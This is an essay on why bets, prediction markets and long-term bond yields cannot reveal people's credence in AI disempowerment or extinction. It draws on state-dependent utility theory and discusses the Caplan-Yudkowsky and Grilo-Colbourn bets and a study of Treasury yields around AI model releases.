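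The gap between a third and .4054 is modest because exchange rates in the example vary by only half. The value of money could change far more in a world transformed by AI. Suppose someone is indifferent between receiving $1, adjusted for inflation, if AI multiplies world output by ten and receiving $1 if output stays roughly where it is. An observer who treats the dollar as the constant prize will infer that she gives the transformation a probability of 50%. Another observer might instead treat as constant a fixed tiny share of world output, worth $1 in the ordinary future and $10 in the transformed one. If her utility is proportional to dollars at these amounts, she will value the share ten times as much in the transformed future, and this observer will infer a probability of 10/11, or 91%. A dollar buys the same goods in both worlds, while a share of output preserves her place relative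 to everyone else. Which prize to treat as constant depends on what she values, and the choice changes the implied probability by 41 percentage points.

### From 20% to 2.4%

For disempowerment, the effect will usually go the other way. Suppose the woman's credence is again 20%, and a dollar is worth a tenth as much to her if humans lose control. When she bets, she then gives a dollar a weight of 0.8 if humans keep control and 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 if they lose it, so her bets imply a probability of 0.02/0.82, or 2.4%. She would stake $100 on humans losing control only if she stood to win at least $4,000.

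The calculation is easiest in odds, the probability of an event divided by the probability that it does not happen:

implied odds = scale factor × the person's own odds

Her own odds are 0.2/0.8, or 1 to 4. A scale factor of one tenth turns them into 1 to 40. The observer has to work backwards from the 1 to 40, and the answer depends on a scale factor he can't see:

| Scale factor under disempowerment | Credence that fits an implied probability of 2.4% |
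|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4% |
| 0.5 | 4.8% |
| 0.1 | 20% |
| 0.01 | 71% |
| 0.001 | 96% |

Many people who turn down bets on disaster simply think the disaster improbable, so the bottom rows are not a likely account of most of them. But their refusals alone do not show this. Anyone who cites the refusals as evidence of low credence needs a separate reason to think that money would keep its value if the disaster happened.

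Indifference between the two sides of a bet doesn't fix a probability either. Suppose a person doesn't mind which side of an even-money bet on disempowerment she gets, whatever the stake. Her credence in disempowerment could be one half, but Baccelli shows that it could equally be one third, if a dollar is worth twice as much to her with disempowerment as without it. Some of Ramsey's successors use this pattern of choices to define an ethically neutral proposition of probability one half. Their definition works only if money has the same value to the person whether the proposition is true or false, and choices cannot establish that. Ramsey's own definition requires that the person not care whether the proposition is true, but according to Baccelli it too assumes away the state-dependence it was supposed to guard against.

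### Where dread comes in

The reason why dread of a state leaves ordinary bets alone is visible once we write the utility of a prize x in state s as

u_s(x) = α_s u(x) + β_s

where α_s is the scale factor and β_s the level. Her expected utility for an act f is then

Σ p(s) α_s u(f(s)) + Σ p(s) β_s

The second sum doesn't contain f, so it is the same for every act, including refusing all bets, and cannot affect which act is best.

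Dread and scale factors may be related, but the relationship differs from person to person. Suppose two people both put the probability of disempowerment at 20% and dread it equally. One expects it to leave her with a third of the wealth she would otherwise have, while the other expects a comfortable captivity in which she is ten times richer. If the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to wealth for both of them, a common assumption in economics, their scale factors for small bets are 3 and one tenth, and their implied probabilities are 43% and 2.4%. Knowing how much they dread disempowerment would not help an observer predict which of them bets as if it were more likely.

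Levels do matter if the bet can change the probabilities. In Baccelli's example, which goes back to the economist Jacques Drèze, an archer who will win $100 if he misses the target can miss on purpose. If an act f can influence which state occurs, we have to replace p(s) with p_f(s), the second sum becomes Σ p_f(s) β_s, and the levels no longer cancel. An office worker betting on disempowerment can ignore this, but the head of an AI company who is offered a very large sum if humans lose control probably shouldn't. Her reluctance to take the bet might come from horror at the outcome as well as from doubt that it will happen.

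### Four ways to lose interest in money

A state can multiply the value of money by a constant, but it can also change that value in other ways. Baccelli returns to Mr Smith, the surgeon whose wife faces a dangerous operation, and considers four ways he might react to her death. If she lives, x dollars are worth x to him. If she dies, he might become cautious (x dollars are worth √x), ascetic (−x), devastated (the same amount whatever x is) or downhearted (½x).

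The cautious Mr Smith ranked the same two events in one order when he bet small sums and in the opposite order when he bet large ones. Such a reversal is not irrational. Baccelli argues that P4 is a consistency requirement on the method of measurement, and that there is no reason why someone's attitude to risk should stay the same in every state. Some people might well show this reversal when they bet on disempowerment. If AI systems controlled most of the economy, a person's first few thousand dollars could buy food and shelter, while the next million bought very little because humans were no longer allowed to own land or companies. She might then bet on disempowerment when the prize is small and on some less likely event when it is large.

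If his wife died, an ascetic Mr Smith would give up worldly things and prefer less money to more. Baccelli sets Mr Smith's credence that she will die at one third. Mr Smith still wants a dollar for certain, because its expected utility is 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 1 = 1/3. But a dollar payable only if she dies has an expected utility of −1/3, while a dollar payable on an impossible event has an expected utility of 0. He therefore prefers to bet on the impossible event, as if he thought it more likely than her death. His choices satisfy P4 but violate P3, a combination that Baccelli had not found discussed in the literature.

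It is hard to find an AI future that would make people want to be rid of all their money, including their savings, as asceticism does. Plenty of people would feel ashamed to profit from a bet on disaster, but that shame applies only to the winnings, and they would still be glad of ordinary savings if the disaster came.

Mr Smith thinks his wife is as likely to die as to live, and if she died he would be too devastated to care about any prize. His preferences satisfy all of Savage's axioms, yet an observer who applies Savage's theorem will conclude that he is certain she will live. Of the possible AI outcomes, human extinction is most like this case, because nobody would be left to spend the winnings. Disempowerment is less like it, because most people would presumably still care whether they had enough to eat.

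Baccelli distinguishes two reasons why a state can be null. A state is cognitively null if the person thinks it cannot happen, and conatively null if nothing she could receive there matters to her. An observer can't tell these apart from her ordinary choices, because in both cases the state adds the same amount to the expected utility of every act. The earlier condition that q must be positive in the same states as p is therefore too strict. *Expected Utility in 3D* shows that an observer can give a null state any probability below 1 without contradicting any of her choices.

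Suppose Mr Smith would be merely downhearted if his wife died, carrying on with his life but enjoying everything half as much. If he thinks she is as likely to live as to die, his bets weight her survival at 0.5 and her death at 0.25, half of 0.5. The observer therefore infers that he gives her a two-thirds chance of living. Disempowerment could well have this effect on someone who expected shops, holidays and doctors to survive but thought they would mean less to her. As with the devastated husband, all the axioms hold, so checking her bets for consistency will not reveal the observer's mistake.

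### Savage's answer to Aumann

Savage replied to the letter in which Aumann described such a case, and Drèze later printed both letters as an appendix to one of his essays on decisions under uncertainty. According to Baccelli, Savage gave the same answer he had already given for the picnic, where the real prize was a swim with friends and not the bathing suit. On this view, Mr Smith is choosing between "$50 and the operation has succeeded" and "$50 and the operation has failed", not between sums of money. Once we describe the prizes this fully, each can have a fixed value.

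This removes the contradiction from Mr Smith's bets, but Savage's method needs more than a fixed value for each prize. It also needs acts that deliver the same prize in every state. After the redescription, one of these acts would have to deliver "$50 and the operation has succeeded" in a state where the operation has failed. For AI futures, one would have to deliver "$500 and humans are in control" to people who have lost control. Nobody can offer such an act, and it isn't clear what it would mean to prefer one. Baccelli adds that the redescription explains away too much. It turns any change in a prize's value into a change of prize, so P3 and P4 can no longer fail in these cases, although Savage put them forward as substantial conditions that someone's preferences might not meet. Insurance economists could no longer say that illness changes the value of money, though they have good reasons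 to say so.

Gaifman and Liu (2015), in *Context-Dependent Utilities*, find the same flaw in Savage's most ordinary examples. In one of them, a man has five good eggs in a bowl and has to decide whether to add a sixth, which may be rotten. One possible result is a six-egg omelette, and Savage's theorem assumes that some act would produce it in every state, including the one in which the sixth egg is rotten. In the picnic example, redescribing the results makes the problem worse. A person can own a bathing suit anywhere, but to receive "a refreshing swim with friends" in every state, she would have to enjoy the swim while also sitting on the beach with her new racket.

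They propose a weaker assumption, and prove that just two constant prizes, one better than the other, are enough for Savage's other postulates to yield a probability, and a utility for every act with finitely many possible results. The worse prize has utility 0 and the better one has utility 1. To value an act ranked between them, we look for an event such that the person is indifferent between the act and a bet that pays the better prize if the event happens and the worse one if it doesn't. The act's utility is the probability of that event.

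This solves the problem with the omelette, since a decision theorist no longer has to imagine turning bad eggs into good ones. It doesn't solve the problem with bets on AI, because the difference in value between the two prizes must be the same in every state, which is the assumption that the scale factor is 1. If the prizes are $0 and $500, the measured probability for the woman whose dollars lose nine tenths of their value is still 2.4%. Two suitable prizes are easier to find than infinitely many, but for extinction there may not be even two. She would have to care about them for their own sake, and it would have to be possible to settle them after everyone is dead. The survival of a coral reef might be one example, but she would have to care about the reef exactly as much whether or not there were people left to see it.

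### Jeffrey's theory and the price of doing without constant prizes

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey built a decision theory without constant prizes. In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), he treats acts, states and outcomes alike as propositions, statements that may be true or false. Preferring one proposition to another roughly means finding it better news. "I receive $500 and humans lose control" is a proposition, and no one has to imagine that outcome occurring in a world where humans keep control.

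Each proposition X has a probability P(X) and a desirability des(X), which is an average over the different ways X could turn out to be true:

des(X) = P(Y given X) × des(X and Y) + P(not-Y given X) × des(X and not-Y)

For a given person, the news that humans will lose control is as bad as the average of the worlds in which they do, with each world weighted by how likely she thinks it would be if they did. The desirability of the news therefore depends partly on her beliefs. She can give each state any value, and the theory does not assume that anything is worth the same in every state.

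The price is another kind of non-identification. The mathematician Ethan Bolker worked out in the 1960s how much preferences of this sort can settle. His theorem covers preferences that satisfy Jeffrey's theory over a set of propositions which we can always divide more finely. If P and des represent such preferences, so do P′ and des′ whenever

P′(X) = P(X) × (c·des(X) + d)

des′(X) = (a·des(X) + b) / (c·des(X) + d)

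for numbers a, b, c and d that meet three conditions, and no other pairs represent them. The quantity ad − bc must be positive, which keeps better news ahead of worse. For every proposition X, c·des(X) + d must be positive, so that no possibility gets a negative or zero probability. And c·des(T) + d must equal 1, where T is a proposition that is certain to be true, so that the new probabilities add up to 1. When c is 0, d has to be 1 and the probabilities stay as they were. All the trouble comes from the other values of c.

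Suppose the woman gives a bad future a probability of .2 and a desirability of −4, and a good future a probability of .8 and a desirability of 1. The certain proposition then has a desirability of .2 × (−4) + .8 × 1 = 0, so d must be 1. Set a = 1 and b = 0, and try two values of c:

| | P(bad) | des(bad) | P(good) | des(good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20% | −4 | 80% | 1 |
| c = .1 | 12% | −6.67 | 88% | 0.91 |
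| c = −.5 | 60% | −1.33 | 40% | 2 |

For the bad future, c = .1 gives .2 × (1 − .4) = .12, and c = −.5 gives .2 × (1 + 2) = .6. Her preferences are the same in all three rows. Yet the rows differ even on which future she thinks more likely, since the bad one has the higher probability in the last row.

Here, probability trades off against the level of a state, meaning how good or bad she thinks the state itself is. The probability of the bad future multiplied by its desirability is −0.8 in every row, so her preferences are the same whether she sees a small chance of something terrible or a large chance of something merely bad. In Savage's theory, probability trades off against the scale factor instead, and the level drops out because no bet can change it. The level can't drop out of Jeffrey's theory, which includes preferences about the states themselves, such as how unwelcome the news of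 disempowerment would be. Someone who infers her probability from her alarm at the news therefore has to guess how bad she thinks disempowerment would be.

How far the probabilities can vary depends on the best and worst possibilities she can conceive of, because the second condition has to hold for every proposition, including the narrow ones that make up the two futures in the table. Suppose the best possibilities come as close as we like to a desirability of 2 without reaching it, and the worst come as close as we like to −10. Then c can be anything from −.5 to .1, and the probability of the bad future can be anything from 12% to 60%. If the extremes instead lie near 1,000 and −1,000, with everything in the table unchanged, c must stay between −.001 and .001, and the probability of the bad future can only vary between 19.9% and 20.1%. But the probability of a possibility with a desirability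 of −500 could still be anything from half to one and a half times the original figure.

If desirability has no limit in either direction, c must be 0 and the probability is unique. Any positive c would give some sufficiently awful possibility a negative probability, and any negative c would do the same to some sufficiently wonderful one. If desirability is limited in even one direction, other values of c are possible. It is doubtful that anyone's values are unlimited. Even a person who values the future in proportion to the number of happy lives in it has an upper limit if the universe we can reach is finite, although that limit may be so high that it makes no practical difference to most of her probabilities.

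In Jeffrey's theory, preferences can also fix the ratio between the probabilities of two equally desirable propositions, without any assumption about limits. This is because each value of c multiplies both probabilities by the same number. Suppose our woman divides the bad future into a sudden AI takeover, with a probability of 5%, and a gradual loss of control, with a probability of 15%, and would find the two equally bad news. The probabilities become 3% and 9% with c = .1, and 15% and 45% with c = −.5, so gradual loss is three times as likely as sudden takeover in every case.

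However, these preferences are not choices. No one can offer the woman a choice between a takeover and a gradual loss of control, so we can learn that she finds them equally bad only by asking her. Baccelli places Jeffrey in an "introspective" tradition, apart from the economists who want to work from observed behaviour alone. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane also had to go beyond ordinary bets in the theorem where they recover a unique probability. The existence of many equivalent descriptions also does not prove that they are all equally true of her. *Realism and representations in decision theory* argues that descriptions which yield the same preferences can still differ psychologically.

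## Bets and market prices on AI catastrophe

People have bet real money on AI catastrophe, and investors may be betting on it indirectly whenever they buy a long-term bond. To read a belief off such a bet, an observer can start from the formula for a single bettor, whose implied odds are her own odds multiplied by the scale factor of the state in which the bet pays. Run backwards, it becomes

her own odds = implied odds / scale factor

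A contract that pays $1 if humans lose control to AI by 2040 might cost 8 cents today, when a safe bond that pays $1 on the same date costs 80 cents. Dividing 8 by 80 corrects for the wait and gives an implied probability of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. If a buyer is only just willing to pay this price, and expects a dollar to be worth a quarter as much to her after a loss of control as it would be otherwise, her own odds are 4 to 9, a credence of 31%. If she expects it to be worth twice as much, her odds are 1 to 18, a credence of 5%. If she expects it to be worth a quarter as much but also thinks there is only an even chance that contracts and bonds would be honoured after a loss of control, the quarter in effect becomes an eighth, and her credence is 47%.

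A market price comes from many traders with different scale factors and different doubts about being paid, so no single correction can turn the price into the traders' collective belief.

### Contracts that pay after extinction

For extinction the scale factor is zero, so the formula gives implied odds of zero whatever the buyer believes. A commenter on *When people ask for your P(doom)*, an online discussion, illustrates this with a car accident. Suppose you think you have a 20% chance of dying in one and don't care what happens to your money afterwards. Someone offers you a contract for $10 that pays $100 if you die that way. You should refuse it, even though its average payout is $20, and an observer would conclude that you thought such an accident impossible.

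The commenter adds that you should be happy to buy the opposite contract, which pays if you survive, at almost any price up to its full payout, if you use money you would otherwise have saved. The contract moves your savings from futures in which you are dead to futures in which you can use them.

For the same reason, we could learn little from a prediction market on extinction. Suppose the market settles in four years and pays no interest on stakes, while a savings account pays 4% a year. If the price of "extinction" is 10 cents, a trader who thinks this too high can buy "no extinction" for 90 cents and collect $1 if humans survive. But 90 cents in the savings account would grow to $1.05, so she has no reason to push the price of "extinction" down unless it rises above about 15 cents. Her comparison would be the same if she thought extinction as likely as not, because both the contract and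 the savings are useful to her only if she survives. So any price from zero to about 15 cents is compatible with any belief about extinction.

The price of an "extinction" contract stays above zero only if somebody is willing to buy it. Some buyers may want to make a point, and others may hope to sell at a profit when people become more alarmed. A rising price could then be a fairly good sign that traders expect more alarm, without showing that they expect extinction.

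### Bets paid in advance

A bet on extinction can work if the optimist pays first. The best-known such bet is between the economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI would probably kill everyone. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 in January 2017, and Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI acting outside human control has not ended the world by 1 January 2030 (Caplan 2017).

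Caplan wins if any biological humans are still alive on the Earth's surface on that date, so Yudkowsky would have to pay even if AI systems had taken control and let people live. The terms also mention events of "little humane value", but this evaluative phrase matters only if no such humans are left.

Yudkowsky can spend the $100 whether or not the world ends, and he repays only if it doesn't. If he values money in proportion to the amount, he breaks even when

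100 = (1 − p) × 200 / (1 + r)^13

where p is his credence that AI will end the world in time and r is the rate at which he discounts money each year, after inflation. The table shows the credence above which he gains from the bet. The last column does the same for a later bet of €10,000 against €20,000 over about three years and eight months.

| Real discount rate | $100 against $200 over 13 years | €10,000 against €20,000 over 3.67 years |
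|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% | 46% |
| 5% | 6% | 40% |
| 10% | gains at any credence | 29% |

Someone who discounts at 5% a year should take Yudkowsky's side of the bet even if they think there is only a 10% chance of the world ending. Caplan recognized this and described the bet as primarily one that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, the rate at which $100 doubles in thirteen years. The economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments how the bet differed from any other loan.

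Paying in advance means that the winner doesn't have to be alive to collect, but the value of money still matters. The bet now compares a dollar in 2017 with a dollar in a 2030 that humans have survived to see. Suppose Yudkowsky discounts at 2% a year, which alone gives him a break-even credence of 35%. Suppose he also thinks that if AI goes well, everyone will be so rich that a dollar is worth half as much to him. If he expects this in half of the surviving futures, his break-even credence drops to 14%. If he expects it in all of them, he gains from the bet even if he is certain that nobody will die. Someone who expects AI to make everyone rich can therefore have the same reason to take the money as someone who expects it to kill us.

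Caplan also has to consider whether Yudkowsky will pay. With a 10% chance of default and a discount rate of 2%, Caplan should lend only if he puts the probability of the world ending below 28%, compared with 35% if repayment were certain. One commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky's reliability as a debtor might be related to his views on AI. Someone who is sure the world is about to end has little reason to save money to repay his creditors. But if Yudkowsky set aside $200 to reassure Caplan, he would have less to spend before 2030 than if he had never made the bet.

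In the same comments, Yudkowsky wrote that the bet did "not necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance" on his part. He had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, one on the board game Go and one on the presidential election, while Caplan kept winning his. Yudkowsky wanted to use Caplan's luck by having him bet on the survival of the world, though this seems to have been largely a joke.

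### Larger stakes and shorter terms

The bet in the last column of the table, described in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us all* (Grilo, 2024), is between Vasco Grilo and Greg Colbourn. Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign Colbourn supports that aims to halt the development of advanced AI. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, Colbourn must transfer €20,000, adjusted for inflation, to Grilo or an organisation Grilo chooses in January 2028. Colbourn had said that artificial general intelligence was zero to five years away and would bring doom with a probability of about 90%. Grilo put the risk of human extinction at about one in ten million a year.

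This bet measures beliefs better than the one between Caplan and Yudkowsky. Doubling the money in under four years is a real interest rate of about 21%, so ordinary differences in discounting have much less effect on the break-even credence, which falls only from 50% to 40% as the discount rate rises from zero to 5%.

But Colbourn had other reasons to accept. According to Grilo, Colbourn's median date for extinction was slightly after January 2028, which meant he expected to lose a little money. Colbourn said that he valued a donation to PauseAI now far more than one twice as large in 2028, and that he expected his risky investments to more than double if humans survived. His main motive was to show publicly that he was serious. Some commenters objected that bets become a worse guide to what anyone believes when some people accept a financial loss for the publicity. That seems right, although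 the €20,000 is still quite good evidence that Colbourn was sincere, if poor evidence of whether his credence was 30% or 60%.

Grilo worked out how much default he could tolerate. Investing the money at a real return of 5% would have multiplied it by 1.2, while full repayment would double it, so he needed to expect at least 60% of the payment. He expected about 90%. Others wanted better security. Colbourn offered to bet up to $250,000 and to sell a rental house if he lost, but he had heard that a court would probably not enforce a contract secured on the house. An escrow account would have required him to lock up the money, and another commenter thought he would do better to donate what he had immediately than to lock up twice as much.

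Colbourn has since taken the original bet too. Caplan (2026), in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, reports paying him $250 in return for an inflation-adjusted $500 if the world has not ended by 1 January 2030. With under four years to run, the break-even credence is about 40% at a discount rate of 5%. Caplan's bet with Yudkowsky had the same end date and also doubled the money, but its break-even credence was only 6% because it had longer to run. The two bets are therefore not equal expressions of alarm.

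### Betting on the futures where money is useful

Some people worried about AI have suggested betting on protective policy instead. Suppose a woman gives a moratorium on new data centres a 20% chance of passing. She thinks humanity has an 80% chance of surviving with the moratorium and a 40% chance without it, and money is useful to her only if she survives. When she bets, she gives the moratorium a weight of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 and its failure a weight of 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. Her implied probability is 0.16/0.48, or 33%, so she would pay up to 33 cents for a contract she thinks has a 20% chance of paying $1.

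She can bet against anyone who disagrees about the politics, whatever they think about AI, and a winner will often be alive to collect. If an observer already knows her 20%, the price she will pay also shows that she thinks the moratorium would double the chance of survival. It doesn't show how high that chance is, because she would make the same bet if she thought the chance was 8% with the moratorium and 4% without it.

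It is hard to say in which future a worried person most wants money. If excellent policies pass and AI then makes everyone rich, an extra dollar may be worth little to her. A campaigner may need it most if a law has narrowly failed and another attempt could succeed. Money tied up in a bet can't pay for campaigning, and whoever takes the other side gains a small financial incentive to block the policy. These bets are probably more useful to traders who want insurance than to observers who want to know how likely the traders think extinction is.

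In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan describes another bet on the effects of AI. Karnofsky, a philanthropist who has written a lot about the subject, expects AI to change the world economy dramatically but is undecided whether for better or worse. He wins $5,000 if Caplan judges that such a change, in either direction, has plausibly happened in any year up to the end of 2044. A bettor who expects money to be worth less in both of those futures than in an ordinary one will seem less confident of dramatic change than she is, like the person who gave it an even chance but bet as if the chance were about one in five.

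### The challenge to trade on doom

The economist Tyler Cowen has asked why people who expect AI to end the world don't act on that belief in financial markets. Some of them answer that they did, by buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia and getting rich. The blog Strange Loop Canon, which takes up Cowen's question, points out that this was a bet that AI would become important, not that it would become deadly.

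The blog suggests trades that fit the belief better. A pessimist could buy put options, which gain value when share prices fall, or bet that markets will become more volatile or that interest rates will rise. With a few million dollars, she could have a bank design a security that pays out when AI causes a disaster. She can profit from most of these trades before any disaster, because prices move as soon as enough investors share her worry. So if she declines to trade, she must think that others won't agree with her in time, or that she can't tell when they will.

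Many pessimists think markets may not panic before a catastrophe. Suppose someone puts catastrophe by 2035 at 40% and expects markets to panic beforehand in only a quarter of those cases. If she buys options that pay off in a panic, they have a 10% chance of paying off because of a catastrophe, perhaps only weeks before it, and she has to keep buying new ones as the old ones expire. She could be right about the catastrophe and still run out of money before it happens. The blog's author at first thought pessimists were making excuses, but came to agree that nobody can trade on a catastrophe that arrives without warning. Cowen's challenge has more force against people who expect years of visible disasters first.

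In his post on the second bet, Caplan writes that he has never met a "doomer" who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the final years, and that people who took their own pessimism seriously obviously would. How obvious this is depends on how likely they think extinction is. If someone in 2026 gives extinction a 20% chance by 2040, spread evenly over those fourteen years, the risk is about 1.6% a year. That lowers the effective interest rate on a loan by only about 1.6 percentage points, so at a rate of 10% she should still turn the loan down, like most people. Similarly, someone who sincerely feared nuclear war in 1962 could have kept paying into a pension.

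Caplan has a better case against someone who gives extinction an even chance within four years. That is a risk of about 16% a year, which would make a loan at 10% attractive. Several commenters told Colbourn that he should have borrowed the money instead of betting. He replied that banks would not lend to him because he had no stable income, that loans secured on cryptocurrency cost about 10% and might go above 15%, and that a loan would not have sent the same signal. Even someone who can borrow may not want to, because she may care about leaving debts if she is wrong, and because the more she spends now, the less she will enjoy each extra dollar.

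Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue in *The Paradox of Doom* that how much people spend on preventing a catastrophe can also be a misleading guide to how likely they think it is. In their model, a person has a chance m of dying in any year and humanity has a chance M of going extinct. A selfish person multiplies the value of anything she would enjoy t years from now by (1 − m)^t × (1 − M)^t, so both risks make her impatient. If she instead cares about her descendants, her own death matters less to her plans, because they can use what she leaves behind. Extinction would kill them too, so M remains in her discount rate in full. They conclude that a greater threat of extinction reduces the incentive to invest in avoiding it. Low spending on prevention could therefore reflect either a high or a low credence in extinction.

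### Why interest rates can't tell growth from extinction

If enough investors discounted the future in this way, real interest rates would rise. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish made this point in January 2023 and developed it in a paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). People who expect to die soon see no reason to save, and people who expect to be far richer later want to save less or borrow more, since an extra dollar will be worth less to them then. Both expectations reduce the supply of loans relative to demand, which pushes rates up.

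A standard approximation for the yearly rate is

real rate ≈ impatience + yearly chance of extinction + γ × growth

where γ measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. With impatience of 1%, growth of 1.5%, no risk of extinction and a γ of 2, the rate is 4%. Now suppose it rises to 6%. Investors may expect growth of 2.5% instead of 1.5%. Or they may expect the old rate of growth and a 2% chance of extinction every year, which adds up to 45% over thirty years. An observer who sees only the 6% can't distinguish a modest improvement in growth from a nearly even chance that everyone dies.

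A low interest rate looks more informative, because it seems to count against both possibilities. Real interest rates on loans of thirty to fifty years were low in 2023, and Chow and colleagues inferred that either transformative AI was unlikely to arrive in that time or markets were badly underestimating it. Their paper supports the link between growth and interest rates with inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, and with surveys of forecasters covering 89 countries. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) cite a later version of the argument in a paper describing a debate among Federal Reserve policymakers about AI and long-run interest rates.

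But the data come from economies with ordinary growth, while Chow and colleagues define aligned transformative AI as technology that makes the world economy grow by more than 30% a year. With a γ of 2, that growth would imply a real interest rate above 60%, far outside the range of their data. They define unaligned AI as technology that causes human extinction, which leaves out disempowerment.

The prospect of disempowerment could raise or lower interest rates, so investors could be quite worried about AI even when rates are low. If they expect AI systems to confiscate their savings, they have less reason to save, and rates rise. If they expect to lose their jobs and influence but keep their savings, they may save all they can, and rates fall. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, note that a disaster that leaves people poor while safe assets keep paying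 can lower rates. In the terms used for bets, a scale factor above 1 for disempowerment lowers the rate, and one below 1 raises it.

The link between growth and interest rates is also less certain than it looks. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that the effect depends on the kind of growth. If AI mostly gave people more of what they already have, an extra dollar would soon be worth less to them. If it gave them valuable new things to buy, such as a longer life, they might save more to afford them. Greater uncertainty about the future can also lower rates by making people save as a precaution.

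The distribution of wealth also affects interest rates, and the economist Caleb Maresca has reached opposite conclusions about the direction in two papers. Maresca (2025) finds that households competing for wealth before transformative AI arrives could push interest rates up significantly. In his later paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the safe rate falls to near zero although growth rises from 2% to 11%. Andrews and Farboodi explain that AI may shift wealth towards people who own risky assets. Those who set the price of safe bonds may then expect to be poorer even though the economy gets richer. An observer who doesn't know which model is closer to the truth can't tell whether a fall in rates means investors have become more or less confident in transformative AI.

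### What bond yields did when new models came out

Andrews and Farboodi tested whether news about AI moves the bond market. The original version of their paper covered AI models released in 2023 and 2024 and found that long-term yields fell. (MIT Sloan's summary, which counts 15 release dates, says that bond prices fell, but a bond's price rises when its yield falls.) The July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. It tracks the yields of ordinary US Treasuries and inflation-protected ones (TIPS) for up to 30 trading days before and after each release.

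Yields fell on average, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. To test whether this could be chance, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random trading days, with the same number of dates in each year, and counted how often equally large movements occurred. After correcting for testing many bonds at once, the p-value was 3.9% for the window of fifteen days on either side of a release and 13.2% for thirty. Another test, which keeps the release dates but shifts the bond data in time, gave 8% and 15%. The evidence is reasonably good for the shorter window, but the movements over the longer one could easily be coincidence.

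Andrews and Farboodi then divided the releases using Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts. The median forecast date for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around 17 releases and later around the other 13. Yields fell clearly around the 17 that brought good news about the pace of progress, with corrected p-values of 0.7% and 4%, but hardly moved around the other 13. The results pointed in the same direction when they left out any one, two or three dates, although for some combinations the results were no longer statistically significant.

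Investors may have been reacting to the risk of extinction, but bond prices may not show whether they were. The study's model calculates an asset's price today by adding up its payoffs in each possible future, each multiplied by the probability of that future and by what a dollar is worth there compared with a dollar now. Economists call this relative worth the stochastic discount factor, and it is the market's counterpart of a scale factor. It is zero if everyone is dead. It may also be zero if AI has made everything so abundant that nobody wants more money, in which case bond prices would be no help in telling that future from extinction.

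If AI news changed only the chance of such an extreme future, the prices of all assets that pay on the same date would change by the same proportion. Suppose the chance of extinction by 2045 rises from zero to 10% and nothing else changes. A Treasury bond and a TIPS bond that both mature in 2045 each lose a tenth of their price, so the ratio between the prices stays the same. Around the AI releases, this ratio changed for bonds with nine or more years to maturity, and more clearly for longer ones. Something other than the chance of extinction must therefore have changed, possibly expectations of inflation. But the ratio depends only on the futures in which money still has value, so it can't show how likely investors think extinction is, or whether they changed their minds about it.

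A simple version of the model shows how much beliefs would have had to change to explain the fall in yields. For the average release, investors would have had to lower either their forecast of yearly growth by 0.049 percentage points or their yearly probability of an extreme future by 0.098 points. The probability has to move twice as far because the calculation sets γ at 2, as in the approximation above. Over all 30 releases, these changes add up to 1.47 points for growth and 2.93 points for the probability. If the whole effect came from the risk of an extreme future, investors would have had to begin in 2022 with a yearly risk of at least 2.93%, or about 59% over thirty years, and then lower their estimate with almost every new model. That is hard to believe, and Andrews and Farboodi call the calculation's assumptions implausible.

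They consider several other explanations for the fall in yields. AI may enrich people who save most of what they earn and look for safe assets, or it may improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. The cost of insuring against a US government default moved little around the releases, which is some evidence that the safety of its debt did not change. Maresca's account of the distribution of wealth also fits the fall in yields. None of these explanations requires investors to hold any particular view about catastrophe. The study gives fairly good evidence that AI news affects what investors will pay for long-term bonds, but we cannot infer a probability of extinction or disempowerment from it.

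## Methods for separating probability from utility

Bets and market prices depend on a scale factor that the observer can't see. *Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2023) quotes a letter in which Savage told Aumann that the problem was serious, but that he would live with it "until something better comes along". Economists and statisticians have since proposed ways to find the scale factor or do without it, using the person's answers about imaginary choices, her power to affect the event, her reaction to news, or her beliefs about a related event. Each method replaces the assumption that money is worth the same in every state with a different assumption.

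### Imagined lotteries

The most direct method is to ask the woman who puts disempowerment at 20% to imagine that a machine will choose the state of the world, with chances she knows. Whatever she really believes, the machine gives "humans keep control" and "humans lose control" a chance of one half each. Would she rather have an extra $10 in the first case or an extra $100 in the second? If she is indifferent, a dollar is worth a tenth as much to her when humans lose control, because

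0.5 × $10 × 1 = 0.5 × $100 × 0.1

Her own credence doesn't affect the answer, because the machine sets the probabilities. Her dread of disempowerment doesn't affect it either, because the machine is just as likely to cause disempowerment whichever prize she picks.

The observer can now take the odds implied by her real bets, 1 to 40 (a probability of 2.4%), and divide them by the scale factor of one tenth. This gives odds of 1 to 4, so her credence is 20%.

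Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind proposed a method for separating probability from utility in 1983. According to Tsakas, it also uses a person's hypothetical preferences between acts, given probabilities that somebody else has fixed. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, who devised the example about dollars and yen, let the person compare lotteries across different states. The second theorem in their paper derives a unique probability by allowing these comparisons.

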